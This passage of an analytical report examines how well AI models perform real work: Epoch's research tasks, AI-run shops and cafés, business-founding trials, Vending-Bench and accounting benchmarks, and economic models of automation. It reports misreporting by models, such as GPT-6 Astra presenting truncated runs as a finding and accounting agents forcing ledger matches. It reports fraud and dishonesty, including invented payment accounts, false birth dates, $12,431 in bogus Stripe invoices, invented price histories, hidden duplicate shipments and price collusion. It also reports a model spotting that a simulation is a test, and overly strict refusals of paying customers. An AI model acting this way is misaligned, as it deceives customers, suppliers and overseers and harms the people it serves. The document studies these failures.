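The 11 tasks exclude basic chart-making, which Epoch removed after finding that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Someone still has to check the charts because the model doesn't always get them right, but a researcher who knows the data can usually tell within a minute whether a simple chart is correct.

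Fable 5.1 failed at another graphic, even though Epoch gave it many examples of the house style. The task required selecting only what the reader needed, but Fable included so much information that the graphic didn't communicate anything well. An Epoch designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple chart.

Both assignments call for a chart, so a list of skills might well count them as the same skill. But with a basic chart, somebody has probably already decided what to show. A firm that saw the first result and handed all its graphics work to a model would be disappointed.

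GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment, a small trial run to find out whether a study will work. It had to test other language models, but it set too low a limit on how many tokens, or pieces of text, each one could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

If a model would answer 80% of the questions correctly with enough room, and the limit cuts off 22% of its runs at random, its measured score drops to about 62%. The cuts are unlikely to be random, because models tend to write more when a question is hard. A model that reasons at length would also lose more runs than a terse one, so the experiment could rank the models in the wrong order.

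The limit was too low for the models to finish, and nobody asked why so many answers were blank before drawing a conclusion from them. A competent researcher might also set the limit too low at first, but a pilot gives the researcher a chance to notice the mistake, raise the limit and run it again.

### How work can be two thirds right and unusable

The average score of 65% may overstate how much of the work the models did. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models earned many of their points on the easier rubric items. In research design, for instance, the models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

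Rubric items also depend on each other in ways that a score doesn't reflect. A rubric for the pilot experiment might have twenty items of equal weight. The model would meet thirteen, such as a sensible question, working code, labelled charts and a clear summary, and fail the seven that concern the token limit, the blank answers and the conclusions. It would score 65%. To fix the work, a researcher would have to raise the limit and repeat the runs. That would change the results, so several of the thirteen items the model had met, including the charts and the summary, would have to be redone.

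An answer can be correct in everything it says and still omit something important. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from the company behind HANDBOOK.md, describes a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US law can exempt up to $250,000 of the gain if the owner lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told her that either date would qualify, but didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. A grader with one item for each date and one for the deadline would give the answer 67%, but a client who didn't know the deadline could lose the whole exemption if her sale fell through.

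The average also hides how the points are spread across tasks. If Epoch weights its 11 tasks equally, a model could average 65% by doing seven perfectly and scoring about 4% on each of the other four. Epoch could then hand over those seven, but in fact every task fell short, so it could hand over none. All-or-nothing grading, as in the coding tests, would have made this obvious.

Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores is that work can be partly right without being acceptable. If so, the effects should grow quickly once models start to get the last few items right, as they already have with the basic chart. This explanation seems right for tasks a firm wants to hand over completely. It is less convincing for the economy as a whole, because people also get value from work they have to correct.

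### When a flawed draft saves time

Whether an unfinished piece of work is worth having depends on how long it takes to check and repair:

time saved = time to do the task alone − time to brief the model − time to check − time to repair

Suppose a report takes a researcher eight hours. If briefing the model takes half an hour, checking its draft takes one hour and fixing it takes two, the model saves four and a half hours. If checking takes three hours and fixing takes six, using the model adds an hour and a half. Both drafts could score 65%, because a rubric counts faults, not the hours needed to find or correct them.

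Ho's article belongs to the second kind. If he spent three minutes on each of his forty comments, the feedback took him two hours, and he still wanted to write the article himself. The article had many small faults scattered through the text. A single large fault, such as a missing graph, would have been quicker to deal with.

By contrast, a basic chart is quick to check. If making one by hand takes an hour, checking it takes two minutes, and the model succeeds four times out of five, the expected time is 2 + 0.2 × 60, or 14 minutes. A bad chart wastes only the two minutes spent checking it. Firms can look for steps like this inside larger tasks, as Epoch did, without waiting for a model that can produce the whole report.

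People can misjudge these time savings, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. Astra's experiment shows another risk. A reader who mistook the blank answers for a finding would have thought that the work was done and that it had saved time.

### The November models

Epoch soon repeated the exercise with six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The six included the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In October, Fable 5.1 had scored 166 and GPT-6 Astra 169.

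Pass-or-fail grading can hide a lot of progress. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index. A model that went from 65% to 90% on Epoch's rubric would still have failed, even though that would be a large improvement for somebody who has to correct the work. The November result is evidence against handing over the tasks unsupervised, but it is a poor measure of how much the models now help.

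Still, even the best general scores don't ensure acceptable work. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that requires long sequences of decisions and clicks. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. Such a model can therefore complete a long task with many steps. But the game has fixed rules and ends in a win or a loss, whereas nobody had written down for Fable 5.1 how much information is too much for one chart.

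### How far the results apply

Epoch is a small research organisation, and 11 tasks are very few. If the tasks count equally, a model that scored zero on one task instead of getting a perfect score would lower its average by nine points. With one attempt per task, part of a score is luck, so the tie between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra doesn't show that they are equally good.

The choice of tasks lowers the scores somewhat. If Epoch had kept the basic chart and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have been about 68%. The effect will grow if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, because the average will cover only the remaining work. Scores could then stay flat over the next year even as models steadily take over more of the work.

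Epoch also judged the work by its own standard. That is a strength, because people who do a job notice faults that an outsider would miss, such as a chart that is accurate but too crowded. But the standard also reflects Epoch's tastes. Ho asked whether he would personally use a result, and another editor might have accepted the article after forty comments. He was also judging software meant to replace him, which can make anyone look harder for faults.

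The models worked under harder conditions than employees usually do. Ho usually gets plenty of comments from colleagues on a draft, and nobody expects a new hire to produce finished work on the first attempt without asking a question. Some of the models' work might have reached the standard after one round of revision. Ho's own trial gives reason to doubt this, though it used a much older model.

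On the other hand, Epoch's tasks leave out some of what makes office work difficult. None of the five areas involves paying suppliers, following a long rulebook or settling a dispute with a customer. The tasks also produce charts, reports, experiment plans and other work that a colleague can check before anyone relies on it, whereas an agent that orders stock or pays bills can do damage before anyone checks what it did.

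## AI models running real shops and keeping real accounts

Since 2025 several companies have let language models order stock, set prices and take customers' money, sometimes for months. The trials are small, and one start-up, Andon Labs, ran most of them. But unlike in most benchmarks, the agent's early decisions affect its later ones, and the customers are real people, some of whom try to get things for free.

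### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves. They also played the wholesaler without telling the model, whose email tool couldn't send real emails.

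Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, but it handled sales and payments badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

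The shop lost money. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the faults.

On 31 March, the model described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. After a real employee corrected it, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after making up a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused it.

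Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's other agents had made a meaningful profit either, even though its staff regularly intervened.

### Procedures helped more than a boss did

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, describes a much healthier business in which loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, and had shops in San Francisco, New York and London. It had a database of customers and orders, could always see what each item had cost, and could collect payment before ordering anything.

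Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The company gives much of the credit to requiring the agent to research an item's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became realistic. Customers had also grown tired of pressing the agent for discounts, which must have made the job easier.

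Adding a manager was less useful. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They ran on the same underlying model and had the same blind spots, much like the AI critics and AI workers in the Remote Labor Index.

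Both agents also missed legal problems. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to agree until somebody told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. Few shopkeepers would have known about that law. But when an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. Most shopkeepers would have hesitated to make that offer, which was well below California's minimum wage.

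Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try to break the system. The reporters used a forged board document, among other tricks, and the agents accepted it. The machine gave away its whole stock and went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

By June 2026 such tricks had become harder to pull off. When journalists at Fortune (2026) tested a newer vending agent, it rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff. But it failed at ordinary clerical work, losing track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once.

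A year into the office shop, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said of it, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (The Executive Brief, *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months*). His company now offers a platform for businesses run by agents, so he has an interest in the matter. The shop, an office fridge, is also about as simple as a business can be.

### A boutique and a café with human staff

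In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, reports that the founders had handed complete control of the shop to the agent, Luna. But in an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said that advisers at Andon Labs help with certain things. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties go to this human board.

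Bloomberg headlined its 2026 story about Luna *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*. According to Slashdot's summary, a reporter from the news site SFGate found in September that the shop had no customers and nothing useful for sale, and was losing money fast.

In August Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone had to remind Luna of the attendance policy it had written. The delay was the agent's failure, and ordinary scheduling software could have flagged the lateness much sooner. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people then reviewed the decision and carried it out. The firm chose to involve them, which doesn't show that Luna would have handled the dismissal badly alone.

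Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Mona started well, turning the lease into a list of urgent tasks, such as registering the food business. Within days it had advertised jobs, screened applicants and scheduled interviews, and it later hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of more than $4,000 in the first 14 days.

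Two unusual deals may account for part of that total. Mona had sold one customer 300 prepaid coffees for $952, and a start-up had paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. If the total includes both, other sales came to only about $200 a day, and the café had to pay its suppliers and staff from its takings. AP (2026) later reported sales of just over $5,700 since mid-April, with less than $5,000 left of the starting budget.

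Mona made some plainly bad purchases. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed such purchases. An equipment list might have prevented the egg order, but an agent should know without a list that canned tomatoes are unsuitable for fresh sandwiches.

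The losses are weaker evidence about the agents' judgment than the eggs and the forgotten policy. Many new boutiques and cafés run by people also lose money in their first months, and neither shop has an equivalent run by people for comparison.

### Fifteen new companies in 77 hours

Andon Labs then gave newer models the whole job of starting a business. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each created five online companies. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each company had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, email and web hosting, and the rules barred cold sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

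| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Every company lost money, even before the cost of running the models, so a model that did nothing would have won. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least because it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. It read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers who were willing to pay, including one who wanted a Santa actor, even though one was available in time.

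Fable 5.2's companies worked more like real businesses. One printed funeral programmes on the day they were ordered. Its two sales brought in $338, but it lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. Only 1.7% of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for typical businesses run by people. At 4%, and with orders of the same size, Fable's five companies would have nearly broken even, with revenue of about $1,640 against costs of about $1,710, before the cost of filling the extra orders.

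Few human founders would have made a profit after three days either. The trial shows that these models could set up a company and sell something, but it was too short to show whether they could keep one going.

Some obstacles had little to do with ability. Online services often ask whoever signs up to accept legal terms and give a date of birth, but an agent has no date of birth. Fable refused to enter a false one. Astra would not accept terms on a company's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help in a trial that allowed none. Gemini 4 Neon needed less help, but it entered invented birth dates twice. An owner could remove this obstacle by opening the accounts in advance. The owner might also prefer an agent that stops at such a form over one that enters false information.

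Agents with fewer rules behaved much worse. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything in 72 hours. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it billed strangers $12,431 through the payment service Stripe for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. Otherwise some would have reached payables clerks, who match each bill to a purchase order partly to catch invoices like these.

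An earlier trial by the same company bears on whether coding skill carries over to other business tasks. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model ran a live iPhone app for 24 hours with instructions to grow the business. It made several sound changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. The model had trouble finding customers but not with the code, though one day is very little time to find customers.

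### Does the simulation predict the shop?

Before these trials, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs one machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, moves stock and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

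| Model (September 2026) | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

These figures come from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). They are well below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs once estimated a good strategy could make in the year.

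Simulated and real results have improved together. The best simulated balance has risen by about $800 a month, and the office shop went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks. But the simulation is much less useful for choosing between models. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth in the simulation in November, and a few weeks later it made 11 of the 12 sales in the trial with real companies. GPT-6 Astra leads the simulation, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in that trial. The comparison is rough because each model had five companies and the Astra versions differ, but it gives no evidence that the simulated ranking predicts real sales.

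Fable scored low because it responded to business events as if they were parts of a test and placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model identified the simulation as a test and even recalled details of the benchmark's published paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and a customer's complaint as an exam question. In a real shop those suspicions would usually be wrong, so the simulation may understate what the model can do.

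Other models' scores may be too high, because the benchmark counts only the bank balance. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a version where several models compete on the same street, they agreed on prices by email and then undercut each other. A real company that fixed prices with its rivals could face prosecution, and suppliers who noticed the tricks would stop delivering.

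The simulation is also easier because its sales depend mainly on things like price, weather and season, whereas Anthropic's staff hurt Claudius most by talking it into discounts and free goods. But bargaining with dishonest suppliers is central to the simulation and was largely missing from the first office trial, where Andon Labs was the only wholesaler.

### Keeping the books for a year

In the first phase of Project Vend, the full history was too long for the model to process at once, so it kept notes of balances and expected cash flow. Better records helped in the second phase, but the agents could still get simple sums wrong. In one message, Seymour Cash gave a sales target of $15,000, sales so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, when the gap was actually $12,350.80.

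An error of $63.55 in a ledger can last, because each month's opening balances are the previous month's closing balances. Suppose a firm pays $12,000 in January for a year's insurance. The bookkeeper should record the payment as an asset and move $1,000 of it to expenses each month. If an agent skips the monthly step, the accounts are wrong by $1,000 at the end of January and by $12,000 at the end of December. The ledger's cash balance still matches the bank statement all year, because the cash did leave the account in January.

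AccountingBench, which the accounting start-up Penrose published in July 2025, tested models on closing a real software company's books month by month from its records. Penrose compared the results with a professional accountant's. The strongest models stayed close to the accountant's figures for the first few months, but by the end of the year some balances were off by more than 15%. When the ledger didn't match the bank records, models sometimes used unrelated transactions to force a match instead of finding the cause.

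This weakens the idea that an agent could safely work on a payables ledger until it matches the bank statement. A bank statement is a weaker check than a comparison between an old program and its rewrite. It confirms only the total and the payments, so an agent can make the ledger match with a wrong entry. The models tested are more than a year old, and today's would probably do much better, but errors still carry forward in the same way. A firm can limit the damage by having an accountant review each month's books before the next month begins, much as outside correction helped Gupta's coding agents.

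### Two firms that brought people back

Large companies have handed customer service to AI on a far bigger scale. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

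Klarna did not reduce the assistant's work, though. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million. The company had evidently succeeded in automating many simple enquiries but misjudged how many customers still needed a person. The figures are Klarna's own, and the staff equivalent doesn't measure how many customers got the right answer.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that team leaders were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, kept the jobs and admitted that its assessment had been inadequate.

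The bank misjudged how much work would be left for people, which would have been a mistake with any model. It published no success rate for the bot, so outsiders can't tell how many callers the bot misunderstood and how many needed something it had no power to do. If a bank doesn't let its bot unblock cards, for example, every customer with a blocked card will still need a person, however good the model is.

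## Does success on some tasks imply automation of the firm?

Commonwealth Bank knew that its voice bot could handle some calls, and it wrongly concluded that it could do without 45 people. Anyone who expects a model to run a firm because it writes good code is making a similar inference, from work that has even less in common with the rest of the firm's. The argument against it goes like this:

1. Language models succeed at some families of tasks, such as fixing well-described bugs.
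2. Success carries over from one family to another only as far as the two share what makes them hard.
3. A firm's work includes many tasks unlike those at which models have succeeded, and nobody has written some of them down.
4. A firm's tasks depend on one another, so a failure in one can spoil the others.
5. Therefore success at some families of tasks does not imply that models can automate the firm.

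What models can do, what work a firm does and how its tasks connect are empirical questions, and better models or new ways of working could change the answers. The claim about carry-over is partly true by definition, but someone still has to measure how much any two kinds of work have in common.

The conclusion is only that success at coding doesn't show that models can run a firm. They might still be able to, and coding success could be evidence that they can, so the argument matters most if that evidence turns out to be weak. The conclusion also holds without the claim about dependence, since a firm with one essential task that no model can do needs a person for that task. Dependence explains why leaving a few tasks undone can harm a firm far more than their share of the hours would suggest.

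### Models that do well on one test usually do well on others

The best objection to the claim about carry-over is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different tests rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for two tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. If coding were an isolated skill, the second figure should be much lower. Epoch's Capabilities Index relies on this correlation across benchmarks.

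Other researchers have applied a method from human intelligence testing to language models. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor underlies the scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one such factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

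Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, because a model from 2025 outscores one from 2019 on almost any test. When Krakauer grouped models by period, the general factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four tests in 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after models trained to reason at length appeared. The later group has only four models, so the drop may be due to chance.

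A correlation also measures only how the models rank, not how good any of them is. Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on a coding test, and 5%, 10% and 15% on settling supplier disputes. The correlation is perfect, but none of them can settle disputes reliably. Microsoft's researchers found a similar gap between short programs, which every model handled well, and business tasks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible reasons why models' scores on unrelated tasks might rise together. A single underlying ability may govern performance on every task, so improving it would improve every score. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want each one. Only in the first case would better coding make a model better at supplier disputes without further work on disputes.

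Epoch found weak evidence for separate abilities. After it removed the general factor, a weaker pattern remained, in which Claude models did better than expected on agent tasks and worse on video and very hard mathematics. TheAgentCompany and OSWorld, which test office and desktop work, were among the tests that contributed most to this pattern. The pattern was only borderline significant, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, tests closer to office work seem to measure something that the general score does not fully capture.

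If developers can collect training data for every common business task, models could become broadly capable even if learning one task does little to improve their performance on others. How models improve may then matter to a firm mainly for tasks that nobody has collected data for, which likely include the firm's own unusual procedures.

### Thousands of workplace tasks

Most of the tests behind these correlations are exams or coding problems. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, looked at ordinary jobs instead. The researchers had GPT-4 pick the tasks in O*NET for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They ended up with 6,648 tasks and wrote one or two examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example, producing more than 60,000 answers.

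People with experience in the job rated each answer from 1 to 9, based on how they thought a manager would see it. A score of 7 meant the manager could use the answer without edits, 8 meant it matched the quality of an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' rate of usable answers rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide". They contrast it with a "crashing wave", in which models would go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on one group of tasks after another.

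Task length had surprisingly little effect on success. A model with a 60% chance of giving a usable answer on one task had about a 53% chance on a task ten times as long. On the mostly technical tasks that METR uses for its time horizons, the same increase in length would cut a 60% chance to about 34%.

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
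| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The models did better on office administration tasks than on computing tasks, which counts against the idea that they are good only at technical work. But the comparison is unfair to computing, because its tasks were six times as long on average and the models could only write an answer of up to 700 words, without running a program and correcting it.

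These results are strong evidence that models can do a broad range of tasks that can be stated in a prompt and answered in text. But the researchers required each task to be self-contained, which excluded opening files, using software and going back and forth with colleagues. They also started from a list of known tasks and kept those that looked suitable for a language model. The study therefore can't show whether models would also succeed at the parts of an accounts-payable clerk's job that make it hard to automate.

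If progress continues at the same pace, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to give usable answers to 88% to 97% of such tasks by 2030. They consider this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The newest models in the study are more than a year old, so today's models may already be ahead of the trend. But even those rates would leave people plenty to do. An agent that had to get twenty independent tasks right in a row would succeed 8% of the time with an 88% success rate per task, and 54% of the time with a 97% rate.

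### Writing software for the rest of the work

A model that can code can also help with other work more directly, by writing programs to do it. For example, a model asked to match a thousand invoices to purchase orders could read them one at a time, but it might make a different mistake on each attempt. It could instead write a matching program, test it on last year's invoices and run it on this year's. The program gives the same result for the same input, so the firm has to check it carefully only once.

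Brand and Burnham suspected that a coding scaffold such as Claude Code would do better on APEX-Agents' office tasks than the benchmark's own tools. Some of the coding in Anthropic's usage records is probably office work of this kind.

Programs work well for tasks that follow a rule somebody can state, but the model still has to find out what the rule should be. In SWE-CoWork, agents failed partly because they hadn't found out what their colleagues wanted. Similarly, a matching program will flag a disputed delivery charge, but somebody then has to call the warehouse about it. Coding skill is therefore useful for a good deal more of a firm's work than coding benchmarks suggest, but it generally isn't enough when someone has to ask other people for information.

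### Can models learn what nobody wrote down?

A new clerk, like an agent, doesn't know the unwritten parts of the job. The clerk emails the warehouse manager, gets no answer, tries a text message, and remembers to text next time. An agent could do the same if its scaffold let it keep notes, so unwritten tasks don't necessarily require people. The agent would have to notice that the text worked where the email failed, judge that this was worth recording, and find the note when it next needed to reach the manager.

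Evidence that today's agents can do this is mixed. Better records helped Anthropic's shop agent, while written plans drawn from earlier attempts helped GPT-5 but not Claude Sonnet 4.6. A firm could also train a model on its own records, much as Microsoft's researchers trained one on practice tasks. That works for requests that come up often and leave a result software can check, but a dispute that arises twice a year provides very little to train on.

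Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. He suggests testing this by measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, which people do fast. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that such weaknesses will fade quickly once AI automates AI research. His forecast is about models nobody has built yet, which he expects to learn flexibly from all sorts of experience.

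Automation may also produce the data for more automation. If an agent handles all the routine invoices, its records include the ones that went wrong and how people fixed them. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data from some tasks helps to automate others. Under some conditions, machines eventually take over every task, but the last tasks are automated slowly because the share left to people shrinks as a power law. For example, if that share were inversely proportional to time and fell from 20% to 10% in five years, it would take another ten years to reach 5%. This result comes from a mathematical model, and the speed in a real firm would depend on how much one task's data helps to automate another.

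For now, the claim about unwritten work stands, but largely because so few tests include such work. An agent's performance on its first day at a simulated company is little evidence of how it would do after a year there, and most of the shop trials were too short or too heavily supervised to show whether the claim is true.

### Weak links

Economists have a standard way to describe work in which the parts depend on one another. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the rubber seals that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although the shuttle had thousands of other components. In his model, the qualities of the tasks multiply:

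expected value = value of a perfect product × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after a worker performs that task. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise, or one who always does it slightly badly and reduces the product's value by 5%. The first kind of worker is a greater concern for a payables department.

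Suppose a payables job has five tasks. The clerk does four of them at a quality of 0.95 but settles disputes at only 0.60, so multiplying the five qualities gives about 49% of the work's full value. If a model did the four routine tasks perfectly, the figure would rise to 60%. It would help more if the clerk instead raised the quality of dispute handling to 0.90, which would bring the figure to 73%.

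Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good chef. This assumption seems to fit AI poorly because a firm can cheaply run a hundred copies of an agent on the same dispute, although the extra attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one is right.

Many tasks in a firm don't depend on each other this closely. If an agent replies late to a colleague, the payment run can still go out. Firms also put checks between stages so that one person's mistake doesn't spoil the next person's work. Kremer allows for this in a version of the model based on Rembrandt's studio, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if their work was acceptable. The best workers belong in the last stages because a mistake there wastes everything done before it. By this reasoning, a firm might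 let an agent prepare payments and have its most careful employee release them.

Models can also handle tasks that depend on each other. In ORGWorld, Claude Fable 5.2 completed most of its simulated office days, although they were full of connected duties. Because success rates multiply across a chain of tasks, a model has to do each task more reliably, but one that is reliable enough can complete the whole chain.

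### What happens to the person's remaining work

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* uses a model in which the quality of a manual task is proportional to the time spent on it. Suppose a clerk spends 20 hours a week matching invoices and 20 hours on disputes. If a machine takes over the matching and does it as well as the clerk did, the clerk has 40 hours for disputes. The quality of the dispute work doubles, and so does the value of the job's output. Even if the machine's matching were only 60% as good as the clerk's, the value of the output would rise by a fifth (0.6 × 2 = 1.2).

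That example also shows where the model is too generous. A phone call twice as long won't settle a dispute twice as well, and no supplier would tolerate a 40% drop in matching quality. The focus mechanism is more plausible for a lawyer planning a case than for much of a clerk's work.

The value of automating one task depends on which others remain. If a firm automates one of a job's twenty tasks, it still employs somebody for the other nineteen. If only one task is left, automating it saves the whole salary. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may automate many tasks at once even when the technology improves smoothly. A job could therefore look safe for years because models can't do two or three of its tasks, and then disappear soon after they learn to.

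In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes what may happen in the meantime to an accounting clerk when software takes over the routine bookkeeping. The clerk is left with exceptions, problem-solving and conversations with clients. That job is harder, so it may pay more, but fewer people may be employed to do it.

### Why automating 80% of the hours gives at most a fivefold gain

Suppose a payables department has five clerks who work 200 hours a week between them. An agent takes over tasks that used to fill 160 of those hours, or 80%. The same work now takes 40 hours of human time, one fifth of the original. Making the agent faster won't reduce those 40 hours, even if it finishes its share instantly.

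This applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a program can speed up when only part of it can run in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human effort in work with AI, and treats the new or unfamiliar part of a task as the part that can't speed up.

Somebody also has to check the agent's work. If a is the share of hours automated, and c is the checking time as a fraction of the time the work used to take, then:

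gain = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a × c)

| Checking time, as a share of the time the automated work used to take | Human hours per week | Gain in output per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 times |
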